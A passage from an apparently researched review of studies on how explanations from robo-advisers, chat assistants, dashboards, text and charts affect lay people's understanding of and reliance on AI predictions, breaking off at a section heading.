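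The participants also had no money at risk, since the plans were fictional. Real clients might already have firmer opinions about what they want, in which case explanations would influence them less.

The dialogic format presented the same content as the static chart in prepared messages. Unlike with a modern chat assistant, users could not type "but I need this money in two years". Most of the case for conversation depends on that ability to object and get an answer. Robex found that making an explanation look like a conversation can be enough to raise trust, but it did not test whether clients who can ask questions would catch more bad advice.

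### A trial with real clients

Unlike Robex, the study by Boulu-Reshef and colleagues involved clients investing their own savings. Over 105 days, 3,856 people signed 4,645 savings-plan contracts with the French robo-adviser. The firm classed 87% of them as novices in financial experience, although 40% counted as knowledgeable based on their answers to its finance questions. The firm did not ask about machine learning.

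The firm randomly assigned every account either to the usual recommendation screen or to one with the bar chart of factors. Clients who came back stayed in the same group. Clients in both groups could open a "Modify" panel to choose a different score. The researchers counted a recommendation as accepted if the client confirmed exactly the recommended score.

There was reason to expect the chart to increase acceptance. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reported an experiment in which an algorithm made an error. Adoption of its advice then fell by 41% among people who had no explanation and by 16% among people who had a feature-based explanation. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggested that explanations help people stay with an adviser they might otherwise abandon.

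The French clients showed no such effect. They accepted 55.26% of recommendations with the chart and 54.63% without it. The margin of error for that difference is about ±3 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large change in acceptance far more firmly than an experiment the size of Robex could. The chart also did not affect how often clients opened the panel, changed their score or went back through the process.

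Clients' prior preferences seem to have mattered more. Acceptance was between 80% and 90% for scores of 2 to 6, but below 50% for a score of 8 and below 40% for a score of 9. Clients departed from the recommendation in 2,093 contracts, taking more risk in 1,645 and less in 448. Nearly three-quarters of clients who rejected a score of 8 chose 10, which puts everything in shares. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues infer that many had decided on an all-share portfolio in advance. A chart explaining why the algorithm chose 8 gives such clients little reason to reconsider, particularly as it doesn't show what is wrong with 10.

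The chart was also a fairly weak explanation, because its bars showed only averages for each score. In its account of Robex, the ACPR had already criticized robo-advisers for sometimes giving reasons that were too generic and not precisely linked to the client. The trial did not test how clients would respond to reasons drawn from their own answers. Robex did provide such reasons, with no significant gain in reliance, so personalizing the chart is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

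### Phones, first visits and cautious clients

The device a client used predicted acceptance better than the chart did. Clients on phones had about 37% higher odds of accepting than those on computers, after the researchers adjusted for age, income, financial knowledge and other differences. For example, if half of computer users accepted, about 58% of comparable phone users would. Phone users also opened the "Modify" panel less often.

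The phone may not be the cause, because clients chose their own devices and those who sign up on a phone may already be more willing to accept what they are offered. But Boulu-Reshef and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment that assigned devices at random and found smartphone users about 12 points less willing to pay for useful information. Small screens may therefore discourage checking to some extent. That would make phones attractive to firms that want clients to accept recommendations, but hazardous for clients whose recommendations are unsuitable.

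First-time users had about 39% higher odds of accepting the recommended score than returning users, whose accounts predated the trial. First-time users accepted more often even though they also opened the panel and changed their score more often. Perhaps they looked around without a firm preference and came back to the suggestion, whereas returning users had already made up their minds. Clicks are therefore not a reliable sign of independence, since someone can explore the alternatives thoroughly and still accept the recommendation.

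Chance is a likely explanation for one result that initially suggested the chart had changed behaviour. Among clients who chose a safer portfolio than the recommended one, computer users who saw the chart moved about 0.4 of a step further down the scale than those who did not. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether clients had used the platform before. It also came from a subgroup of 448 contracts, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

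The trial included only people who signed a contract, so its data omit any clients who left because the chart made them realise the plan was wrong for them, even though leaving might have been their best decision. The two groups signed similar numbers of contracts, 2,291 with the chart and 2,354 without. Assuming the firm assigned accounts evenly, the chart is unlikely to have driven away a large share of clients, but the firm did not allow publication of how many people began the process.

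### What acceptance cannot show

An explanation can change the quality of clients' decisions without changing the acceptance rate. For example, the chart might lead some clients to accept suitable advice they would otherwise have rejected, and the same number to reject unsuitable advice they would otherwise have accepted.

| Hypothetical outcome | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
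| Accept a suitable recommendation (of 800) | 440 | 490 |
| Accept an unsuitable recommendation (of 200) | 110 | 60 |
| Total accepted | 550 | 550 |

In this example, the chart leads 50 people to decline an unsuitable plan and 50 others to accept a suitable one, so the firm's acceptance rate stays at 55%. If the chart instead led 50 people to accept an unsuitable plan and 50 others to decline a suitable one, it would do serious harm, and the acceptance rate would still be 55%.

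The French data make a large hidden shift of this kind less likely, because the size and direction of clients' changes were also similar in the two groups. If the chart had alerted many people to recommendations that were too risky, more of them should have moved down the scale. But no one independently judged which score suited each client, so the trial can't show how many decisions were good or bad. A client who rejects an 8 and takes a 10 may be reckless, or may have large savings elsewhere and thirty years before needing the money.

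A firm could collect some of the missing evidence without deliberately giving anyone bad advice. Independent advisers could review a random sample of client files, without seeing the algorithm's score or the client's choice, and record the range of scores they would consider suitable. Researchers could then check whether clients who saw an explanation ended up inside that range more often than clients who did not. The study would need many files, because reviewers would sometimes disagree and recommendations far outside the range would probably be rare. But it would test whether explanations help clients end up with plans that suit them, which is what the duty to give reasons is meant to achieve.

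## Questioning a chat assistant versus browsing a dashboard

Robex's messages looked like a conversation, but clients could not reply to them. Other research groups have built assistants that users can question and compared them with dashboards, written reports or fixed lists of answers. The results depend heavily on the participants' task. Chat often makes it easier to find facts about a model, but that does not necessarily help people notice when the model is wrong.

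### How a conversational explainer answers a question

A conversational explainer usually matches the user's question to an explanation method, runs that method on the model that made the prediction, and puts the result into words. For example, if an applicant who was refused a loan asks, "What if I borrowed 2,000 euros less?", the software classifies this as a what-if question and identifies the loan amount as the fact to change. It then runs the model on the same application with the smaller loan and reports the new prediction in a sentence such as "With a loan of 8,000 euros, the model would rate you as creditworthy."

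*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that accepts free text. TalkToModel uses a language model to translate each question into a command in a small programming language, with operations such as "filter", "change" and "predict". In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index rose by ten. The program selects those patients, raises their body mass index and runs the model again. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%, and a fixed template turns the numbers into a reply. If the user then asks about "these people", another operation retrieves the earlier selection, so the user needn't repeat the age limit.

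TalkToModel also chooses between explanation methods. When a user asks why the model made a prediction, the program uses several methods to rank the facts by their influence on it. It then tests each ranking by slightly altering the top facts, which should change the prediction a lot if the ranking is accurate. The user sees the ranking that does best on this test, whereas a dashboard normally shows the ranking from whichever method its designer picked.

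Free text makes the matching step harder. On test questions that crowd workers had reworded, TalkToModel's best translator produced exactly the right command for 63.5% to 76.8% of questions, depending on the dataset. Newer language models can do this without special training, though they still make mistakes. Barbu and colleagues gave six of them 343 test messages about a heart-disease model, along with a catalogue of 20 functions. The models responded correctly to between 72% and 90% of the messages. Some errors would be hard for a user to spot. When a message did not specify a patient, two of the models sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user, who would then get an accurate explanation of someone else's prediction.

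Scripted buttons keep the program from misreading a user's question. In the loan chat that He and colleagues built, each of the five questions on the menu was linked to one explanation method. But users whose question was not on the menu got no answer.

The GPT-4 version suggested the same five questions but also let users type their own, and it averaged 13 calls to the language model per loan application. GPT-4 also wrote the replies, which added a second point where errors could occur. TalkToModel avoids this by using templates.

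### Looking up facts about a model

Much of the hope that chat would beat dashboards comes from a user study of TalkToModel, in which Slack and colleagues compared the chat system with a popular open-source dashboard that explained the same diabetes model. They recruited 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning and 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists, project managers and medical scribes. Almost none of the healthcare workers had studied machine learning, but many had expertise in medicine, the subject of the predictions. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with each interface. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction.

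With the chat, healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions, choosing "could not determine" for the rest, and 92% of their answers were right. With the dashboard, they answered 75% and got 66% of those right. So they answered about 79% of all questions correctly with the chat and 49% with the dashboard. They took a median of 76 seconds per question with the chat and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

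The machine-learning group had similar trouble with the dashboard. Only 62.5% of their dashboard answers were right, compared with all of their chat answers, so lack of technical knowledge was not the main obstacle. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' dashboard errors came from two questions about the most important facts for an individual patient. To answer these in the dashboard, they had to open the right tab, select the explanation for that patient and rank the facts, whereas in the chat they only had to ask.

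The study is good evidence that chat makes explanations easier to find. But participants were told exactly what to look for, and they did not have to judge whether any prediction was right. Someone who receives an unsuitable savings plan has to work out what to ask before a chat assistant can help.

In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues reported a similar advantage for chat in a small comparison that used the same dashboard software. They recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation. The remaining five were a radiotherapist and students of medicine, physiotherapy and public health, none of them machine-learning specialists. With each interface, they each answered six questions about a model whose heart disease predictions were correct for 80% of test patients.

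All five participants could find a patient's prediction and see what happened when one fact changed, whichever interface they used. The interfaces differed most clearly when participants had to say which fact contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat, but with the dashboard all five instead named the fact that was most important to the model overall. The dashboard showed the overall ranking and the patient's own ranking in adjacent panels, and two participants said they were unsure which to use. Similarly, if credit history is the most important fact in general, a loan applicant might not notice that the size of the loan was the main reason for their refusal.

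Participants typically rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard, on a five-point scale, for ease of use, clarity and how well they felt they understood the system. Typical ratings for trust and likelihood of future use were the same for both interfaces. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two equally on everything. All three participants interviewed wanted a tool that combined the two. Participants liked that the chat kept to the patient in question, but they also liked seeing overall and individual rankings together on the dashboard, even though that layout had misled them.

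When asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation, instead of the simple decision tree that produced them. Only a chat could cause this mistake. Someone who confuses the two and has found Gemini reliable for other purposes might put too much trust in a heart-disease model that is wrong one time in five. Barbu and colleagues did not ask participants to accept or reject predictions, so they could not test whether this confusion affects reliance.

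### Learning how a model behaves

Asking questions may also help people learn. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, tested this with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. One group chose questions from a panel and read the answers in a chat window. The other received all the same answers at once in a written report. Participants first guessed the model's predictions by intuition alone. After a learning phase with the explanations, they guessed again on the same cases without help.

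The two groups began at a similar level, but those who chose their own questions predicted the model's output significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). They did not rate their understanding higher than the other group did, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

Mindlin and colleagues suggest that choosing a question makes people think about what they need to know, while a full report can overwhelm them. If so, a web page with a list of questions that reveal their answers when clicked might work just as well as a conversation. The participants who improved most had asked more questions, and they typically found out which facts mattered most before exploring what would happen if one changed. But diligent people may both ask more and learn more, so pushing everyone to ask more questions would not necessarily help.

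The final analysis covered 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers removed those who did not finish, failed attention checks or rushed. They also removed people who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a made-up fact that had no effect on the predictions. Most of those who remained rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or lower. The researchers had chosen income as the topic because everyone has some idea of what affects it. In a trial run, 80 computer science students had struggled with medical data, and some had guessed or searched online for the meaning of terms. A person who doesn't know what a bond is could have similar difficulty with explanations of a savings plan, even if they can choose which questions to ask.

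Free chat produced a larger gain in a smaller study. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited 60 people from a range of academic disciplines who had not taken part in research on explainable AI. Participants saw five images that three image-recognition models had labelled identically, with explanations of which parts of each image had influenced each model. They had to use the explanations alone to pick the model that would be most accurate on new images. They then spent about 15 minutes either rereading an explanation or discussing it with a chatbot, and took the test again.

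Rereading raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2 percentage points. An ordinary chatbot raised it by 8 points, and a version of that chatbot trained to discuss explanations raised it by 21. More accurate answers may explain part of the difference between the chatbots. Reviewers rated about 83% of a sample of the trained chatbot's answers as factually correct, compared with 72% for the ordinary one. The estimates are rough because only five people in each group saw each of the four explanation methods.

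The test also favoured people who took explanations at face value. Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the more accurate models had more sensible explanations, so the model that looked most reasonable was the right choice. But bad financial advice can also come with reasonable-looking explanations. Talking to the trained chatbot raised trust in the explanations by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, and the study could not show whether people would still have trusted a misleading explanation.

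### The loan-approval experiment

A study by He and colleagues tested reliance directly by having 306 people each judge ten loan applicants before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers divided them into five groups of 61 or 62. One group saw the prediction with no explanation. Each of the others could also use either a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that steered them towards their own criteria, or a chat powered by GPT-4. The researchers registered their hypotheses for the first four groups in advance. They recruited the GPT-4 group afterwards as a follow-up, so differences between that group and the others could partly reflect who took part.

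Half of the applicants were creditworthy, and the AI's confidence was high for two of its three wrong predictions. In a pilot, 20 people without AI advice had been right about 60% of the time, so most participants could expect to earn more by following the AI. Recognising its errors as well would add only a little, because each correct decision earned five pence on top of a £4 payment.

The table shows the average results. RAIR measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and RSR measures how often they kept their own answer when only they were right.

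| Explanation | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | RAIR | RSR | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Steered chat | 64% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

Every explanation interface significantly raised agreement with the AI and lowered RSR. When people were right and the AI was wrong, those with no explanation kept their own answer more than half the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the GPT-4 chat. Only the scripted chat raised RAIR significantly compared with no explanation, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups.

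Schoeffer and colleagues' formula for random following suggests that the small gains in accuracy came mostly from following more advice. Someone who followed the AI at random in 86% of cases would be right 64.4% of the time on average, and the dashboard group scored 65%. At 89% agreement, the expected accuracy is 65.6%, and the scripted chat group scored slightly above that and the GPT-4 group slightly below. The group without explanations scored 62%, against an expected 59.6%. Chance may explain much of these small gaps, but there is no sign that explanations made people more selective.

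Spending more time did not make people more selective either. The GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long on the study as the group without explanations. TalkToModel had saved its users time because they were looking for particular facts. The loan participants were not looking for particular facts, and those in scripted conversations had to see at least two kinds of explanation before they could leave.

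### Why the GPT-4 chat may have done worst

The GPT-4 chat's RSR was significantly lower than the dashboard's but not significantly lower than the scripted chat's, so the experiment is only weak evidence that free text is worse than buttons. The chat groups also used different explanations, so either the content of the explanations or the style of the conversation could have affected reliance. Users of the scripted versions opened partial dependence plots about 14 times each, compared with 3.6 times in the GPT-4 group, which used counterfactuals, what-if tests and SHAP more. The scripted menu always listed its options in the same order, which may have steered people towards the plots.

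The GPT-4 group typed or selected 1,946 messages, about 40% of which were suggested questions. Some users asked for the assistant's opinion, for example "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" A reply that agreed with the prediction might have felt like a second opinion, even though the assistant's information came from the model it was explaining. That would make people less likely to stand by their own judgment.

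The GPT-4 group also scored significantly lower than the other explanation groups on tested understanding, which was measured by comparing people's reasons with the model's. They agreed with the AI in 89% of cases but often gave different reasons, which suggests that many accepted its conclusions without understanding how it reached them.

Across the groups that received explanations, He and colleagues found that people who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the important facts tended to have lower RSR and were no more accurate. The illusion of explanatory depth or a general tendency to trust the AI could produce this pattern.

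### Scripted chat, steered chat and dashboard

He and colleagues found no significant difference in self-rated understanding between the dashboard and the scripted chats, and the chats did not improve tested understanding. They concluded that their hypothesis about understanding had no support. In their abstract, they still write that the conversational interface can improve users' understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but their statistical tests do not establish either advantage.

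The result for trust was similar. People with the dashboard or either scripted chat rated the AI higher than people without explanations did on a scale of how understandable and predictable it seemed. The chats' average ratings were slightly higher than the dashboard's, which the researchers counted as partial support for their hypothesis, but the difference was not significant. The type of interface made no significant difference on the other two trust scales.

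The scripted chat and the dashboard may still differ in ways the experiment was too small to detect. RSR was six points lower with the scripted chat than with the dashboard, and RAIR was ten points higher, each with a margin of error of about 15 points. If these differences are real, the chat made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

The steered chat was meant to make people think more critically. Before seeing the AI's advice, participants named the three facts that mattered most to their own decision, and the chat then used those facts as prompts. Someone who had named income, for instance, might see a button for exploring how income affects creditworthiness in general. After showing the model's ranking, the chat showed participants where their own facts ranked in it. The researchers likened this to cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that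 people have to think before they accept its advice.

Steering did not significantly increase trust or appropriate reliance over the ordinary scripted chat. One possible reason is that it compared people's criteria with the model's, which could also be wrong. A participant who thought income was most important might learn that the model gave credit history the most weight, but not which was the better criterion. A person who knows little about lending may well defer to the model.

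### When people can see the model's mistakes

Participants were much better at improving on a model's forecasts in the bike-rental pilot that Kruschel and colleagues reported in May 2026. The researchers told the 42 participants that the model was imperfect and gave them 16 practice cases, half of which it predicted badly. After each case, participants saw how accurate their own forecast and the model's had been, and what bonus they could have earned. During practice, each person had either the chat assistant or the written answers in addition to the charts. They then made forecasts for new cases without feedback, the assistant or the written answers.

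The model's forecasts were off by an average of 121 rentals an hour, and the participants' by 99. The chat group's average error was 101 and the written-answer group's was 98, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chat group scored slightly higher on questions about how the model worked (50% versus 47%) and on locating its errors (34% versus 31%), but neither difference was significant. Participants made only modest use of either aid, although the study took an average of 74 minutes.

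The result is less certain than Kruschel and colleagues suggest when they say they would not expect a much larger sample to change it substantially. With a margin of error of about 13 rentals, the chat could have reduced forecasting errors by as much as 10 rentals compared with the written answers, or increased them by as much as 15. A reduction of 10 would be almost half of participants' improvement on the model.

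Every participant had charts, feedback and some form of help, so the pilot cannot show which of these let them beat the model. Common sense may have been enough for some corrections, such as lowering the model's forecasts for windy days.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (March 2026) had a more favourable result for free chat. It compared a language-model chat with a template-based interface for people choosing which goals a plan should meet. Users could ask, for example, whether they could add a goal without giving up the ones they already had. Among people who used the explanations, the chat was significantly better at helping them improve their plans. Chat users asked about 11 questions on average, compared with about 23 for template users. But the chat system could run several queries to answer one question and ran about 42 per person, so its users got more information with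 less effort.

The comparison left out people who never used the explanations, so it may overstate how much either interface would help a typical user. The task also suited conversation. Users who learn from the software that two goals are compatible can include both and get a better plan. An explanation of a prediction about a loan applicant has no such immediate use, because knowing why the model made the prediction does not reveal whether it is right.

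### Why the studies disagree

The studies differed most in their tasks. Chat did well when people only had to retrieve an answer the system already contained, as with TalkToModel and the planning tool. In the loan experiment, participants also needed to know whether the AI was wrong about the applicant in front of them, which they could not learn from the system.

The benefit of chat also depended on what it was compared with. TalkToModel was compared with a full dashboard that required several steps to answer some questions. He and colleagues gave each explanation method its own tab, so there was less for a chat to simplify. The written answers in the bike-rental pilot were based on questions people had asked in earlier tests, so most users probably found what they needed. A company that already has a clear help page should expect less from a chatbot than one whose customers face a confusing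 dashboard.

Feedback gave the bike-rental participants a chance to learn when to distrust the model. The loan participants got no feedback, so they had to detect errors from the applications and explanations alone. The size of the bonuses may also have contributed to the difference. The bike-rental bonus was worth up to £8, more than the basic payment, while judging all ten loans perfectly earned an extra 50 pence. But the bike-rental participants did not use the chat heavily despite the larger bonus, so pay alone is unlikely to make a chat useful.

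The studies also used language models from different generations. TalkToModel used a small model that needed special training, the loan study used GPT-4, and Barbu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Current models should misunderstand fewer questions and explain financial terms better than GPT-4 did, so the loan results may understate how much people can now learn from a chat. But better explanations do not fix errors in the model being explained. Repeating the loan experiment with a current language model, with and without feedback on the AI's errors, would help separate these effects.

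The loan experiment is probably a better guide to savings advice than the bike-rental pilot is. A client typically makes one decision, has little experience to compare it with, and may wait years to see how the plan performs. Even then, a good result may only mean that markets rose, so the client may never learn that the advice was unsuitable.

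## Words versus pictures in explanations that cannot be questioned

Chats usually answer in sentences, so some effects that seem to come from dialogue may come from the use of words. In the loan experiment, people with the GPT-4 chat rarely kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They may have deferred to the AI because they could ask it questions, or because they were reading fluent prose. Researchers can separate these two causes by showing people a fixed sentence, a fixed picture or both, without letting them ask questions.

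### The chest X-ray study

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI's findings on chest X-rays. All of them had learned to read such images, but none was a specialist radiologist. Few rated their familiarity with AI as very low.

Each participant judged 80 images, 20 in each of four formats: no explanation, a heat map, a text explanation, or both. The order of the formats was random. The study led participants to believe that each format came with a different AI, so that their opinion of one would not affect their opinion of the next, but the same program made every prediction. For each image it suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The program was right in 70% of cases, so each person saw about six wrong findings per format. The best-performing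 fifth of participants earned double pay.

The heat map was a coloured saliency map of the X-ray. The text read like part of a radiologist's report, because the program had learned from explanations in real reports. The two formats differed in content as well as form. The heat map showed only where to look, while the text could also describe how large or severe a finding was and how certain it was.

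### Rating the explanation separately from the advice

Most experiments record whether the AI's advice was right, but Kayser and colleagues also measured whether its explanation was correct. Three experienced radiologists examined each case and decided by majority vote whether the AI's finding was present. They also scored the map, the text and the two together for correctness on a scale from 1 to 7.

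They scored how correctly the explanation accounted for the AI's finding or, if the finding was wrong, how correctly it pointed to features of the image that would be relevant to such a finding. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, could therefore score well by accurately describing a hazy patch that had another cause. The scores measure only medical accuracy, and an explanation that describes the image correctly can still misdescribe how the program reached its prediction.

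Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring half, which gives four situations.

| | Lower-scoring explanation | Higher-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing: the poor explanation exposes the error | Misleading: the good explanation supports the error |
| AI right | Confusing: the poor explanation casts doubt on a correct finding | Convincing: the good explanation supports a correct finding |

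The distinction between right and wrong advice is a little uncertain because the radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present, even after the researchers had dropped the most disputed cases.

### Text made wrong advice harder to reject

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the AI was wrong, participants who had only the text were 6.2 percentage points less likely to reject its finding than with the heat map, and 7.3 points less likely than with both. The effect was larger when the explanation was good. In those cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong finding than if they had seen no explanation.

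The same readiness to agree helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In these cases, text users were 6.6 points more accurate than map users, who more often rejected the correct finding. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average with the other formats. These gains and losses can cancel out. A seven-point loss on the 30% of cases where the AI was wrong lowers overall accuracy by about two points, and a three-point gain on the other 70% raises it by about the same amount.

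Participants liked the text best. Its average rank was 1.85 out of four, compared with 2.05 for the combination, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for the heat map alone. They also thought the AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were the same AI.

Heat maps may have helped partly because their mistakes were visible. When participants correctly rejected a finding, they rated less accurate maps as more useful. If the coloured area lies outside the lungs, a doctor can see at once that something is wrong. Ratings of the text explanations showed no such pattern, probably because incorrect text can still read smoothly.

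The combination of text and maps did best when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong (the "revealing" and "convincing" situations). Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone. The combination still had a significant advantage after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but some of their other results were no longer significant, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

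Kayser and colleagues suggest that text leads to over-reliance because it sounds assertive or human, but they did not vary either quality. Their result does show that the effect can occur without dialogue. Robex raised trust with sentences that looked like text messages, but the X-ray text changed people's decisions without that layout.

### What carries over to lay people

The benefit of the heat map is the hardest result to extend to lay people. A doctor knows roughly where pneumonia shows up on an X-ray and can check the coloured area against that, but a patient can't. Lay people could still use a heat map when the right place is obvious, such as in a photograph of a mole, where anyone can see whether the program has highlighted the mole or a hair beside it.

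Fluent text probably sways lay people too, and it might sway them more. The researchers deliberately recruited people who knew enough not to depend wholly on the AI, and lay people have less knowledge with which to judge a confidently worded explanation. But part of the effect may be specific to medicine. The text imitated radiologists' reports, which doctors are used to relying on, and savers have no similar habit of deferring to written explanations from a robo-adviser.

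Unlike a doctor reading a stranger's X-ray, savers know the facts of their own case, so they can spot a mistaken investment horizon in either a sentence or a chart.

### The same facts in words, sound and charts

An experiment compares words and pictures more fairly if it gives people nearly the same facts in each format. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) did this with 375 people recruited online. Each person rated four statements from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 (not credible) to 100 (credible). An answer counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. The researchers did not report whether participants knew anything about fact-checking or machine learning, but most were probably non-experts in both.

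The explanation gave the probability that the statement was true, how many web articles supported or opposed it, and how credible those sources were on average. One group read this as a short text, another heard a computer voice read the text aloud, and a third saw two bar charts and a pie chart. Two more groups got the charts with either the text or the audio, and a control group had no help from the AI.

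| Format | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Text and charts | 49.6% |
| Audio and charts | 55.3% |
| Audio | 55.6% |

Every format with words was significantly better than no help, but charts alone were not. The 17-point gap between audio and charts is reliable, while the gap of almost nine points between text and charts is about as large as its margin of error. Charts may have helped less because the text opened with a verdict, such as "somewhat credible", whereas the charts showed the numbers behind it and left people to interpret them. Audio may also have benefited because listeners could not skim it.

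Robbemond and colleagues made every explanation agree with the truth, so people could do no better than copy the AI. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how closely people followed it. Across the whole study, accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth, as participants increasingly followed the AI. If some of the advice had been wrong, the formats with words might well have done the most harm, as text did in the X-ray study. Trust scores did not differ significantly between formats, so they gave no sign of this risk.

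Delaunay and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of explanation and its format (words or graphics). The kind of explanation mainly affected how well people understood, and the format mainly affected how confident they were. A lender that turns its bar chart of factors into a paragraph may therefore change how sure applicants feel without helping them understand much more. To improve their understanding, it would probably do better to change the content, for example by adding what would have reversed the decision.

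### What people prefer and what helps them

People with a health problem are more like the clients of an advice service than doctors are. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2023), Szymanski, Conati and colleagues studied 262 people who had recently lived with chronic pain for at least three months. The participants used an app that asked about a flare-up of pain and what they had thought and done at the time. It then recommended a training module, which might be a mindfulness exercise for someone who had been frightened. The researchers did not ask participants what they knew about machine learning.

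The visual explanation showed the themes in a person's answers and highlighted those that contributed most to the recommendation. The text explanation gave a reason, for example that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and that mindfulness can reduce those emotions. Participants first used the app with one format and then with both together.

Most people preferred text and a visual together, but they valued the text more. Of those who started with the visual, 83.7% preferred the version with text added, while 73.7% of those who started with text preferred the version with the visual added. Participants found the visual quick to scan, but some saw it only as a summary of what they had entered, not as an explanation. A saver could reasonably react the same way to a chart of their own questionnaire answers.

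The combination scored higher for usefulness than either format alone. Ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction did not change significantly. Because everyone saw the combination second, some of its popularity may come from participants having more information or being more used to the app. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether people understood the explanations better, which they leave for future work.

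A 2021 study by the same lead author gives a reason for concern about that gap. As Robbemond and colleagues describe it, participants had to identify the reading time of a news article using visual or textual explanations. They preferred the visual ones but performed better with text. According to Szymanski's later paper, lay users misread some complex explanations and could still prefer them to simpler ones. In the X-ray study, people liked text best but did worst with it when the AI was wrong. People preferred different formats in the reading-time and X-ray studies, but in both, their preference was a poor guide to performance.

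### Adding generated text to charts

Language models make it easy to add a written explanation to any chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) reported an experiment with seven types of explanation chart, including a bar chart of the factors behind credit risk, a plot of one patient's mortality risk and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol received an image of each chart, along with facts about the task and the model being explained, and wrote several short paragraphs to accompany it. Each of the 128 participants saw all seven charts both with and without this text, and the order varied between participants.

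After each chart, participants rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction. With the text, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding improved for all seven charts, with gains ranging from 0.19 points for a job-prediction chart to 0.53 for the circuit board. An earlier version of the study, which used texts by GPT-4o, found similar gains among 63 other people.

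The sample was less like the general public than might be expected from recruitment through a survey platform, as 59% of participants said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly. Those who used such tools less often gained more from the text, which is encouraging for non-experts. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but their gains were about the same as those of the full sample.

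Neither rating shows that participants understood more. They did not answer questions about the charts or have to accept or reject a prediction. They spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance, so some may have skimmed it. Truss and colleagues found that almost all of the rise in trust went together with the rise in perceived understanding. People often think they understand something better than they do, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. If that happened here, the added trust was misplaced.

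The language model's instructions also called for any known improvements in accuracy, so the text did more than describe the chart. For the circuit board, it stated that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which is a good reason to trust the system more even for readers who can't read the heat map. The circuit board also had one of the two largest gains in trust. The experiment can't separate the effect of help with reading a chart from the effect of evidence that the system works, and a company generating such texts for its own product would have an obvious interest in including that evidence.

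*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that adds text to SHAP charts in a similar way. The developer supplies plain names and descriptions for the facts the model uses, and also states the model's purpose, the reader's language and whether the reader is an expert. GPT-4o writes the text from these details, the SHAP values and the chart. Five lay people and two doctors compared three explanations of a model that predicted liver disease: the chart alone, the chart with generic text, and the chart with text based on the developer's details.

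On average, the lay people rated how well they could understand these at 1.55, 2.64 and 3.28 out of five, so even the best version scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The doctors gave ratings of 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2 and wanted shorter texts. Ratings from seven people show little more than that a SHAP chart alone can baffle someone without medical or technical training. Some participants also valued having the text in their own language, unlike a chart with English labels.

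Generated text can also introduce errors that the chart does not contain. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the model's average prediction with its prediction for the individual patient. Fewer than 10% of the people in the data had liver disease, while one patient in the examples had a predicted risk of 76%, so this mistake could make a high-risk patient appear to be at low risk. Dwiyanti and colleagues added instructions that define the two terms. Newer language models probably make this mistake less often.

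One of the published examples still has a subtler problem. The text includes a remark that the same patient's high level of a liver enzyme might be due to alcohol use. That is sound general medicine, but the model had only laboratory results and basic personal details, and nothing in the chart concerns alcohol. A lay reader could easily mistake the remark for something the system had found out about them.

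### When a combination is no better

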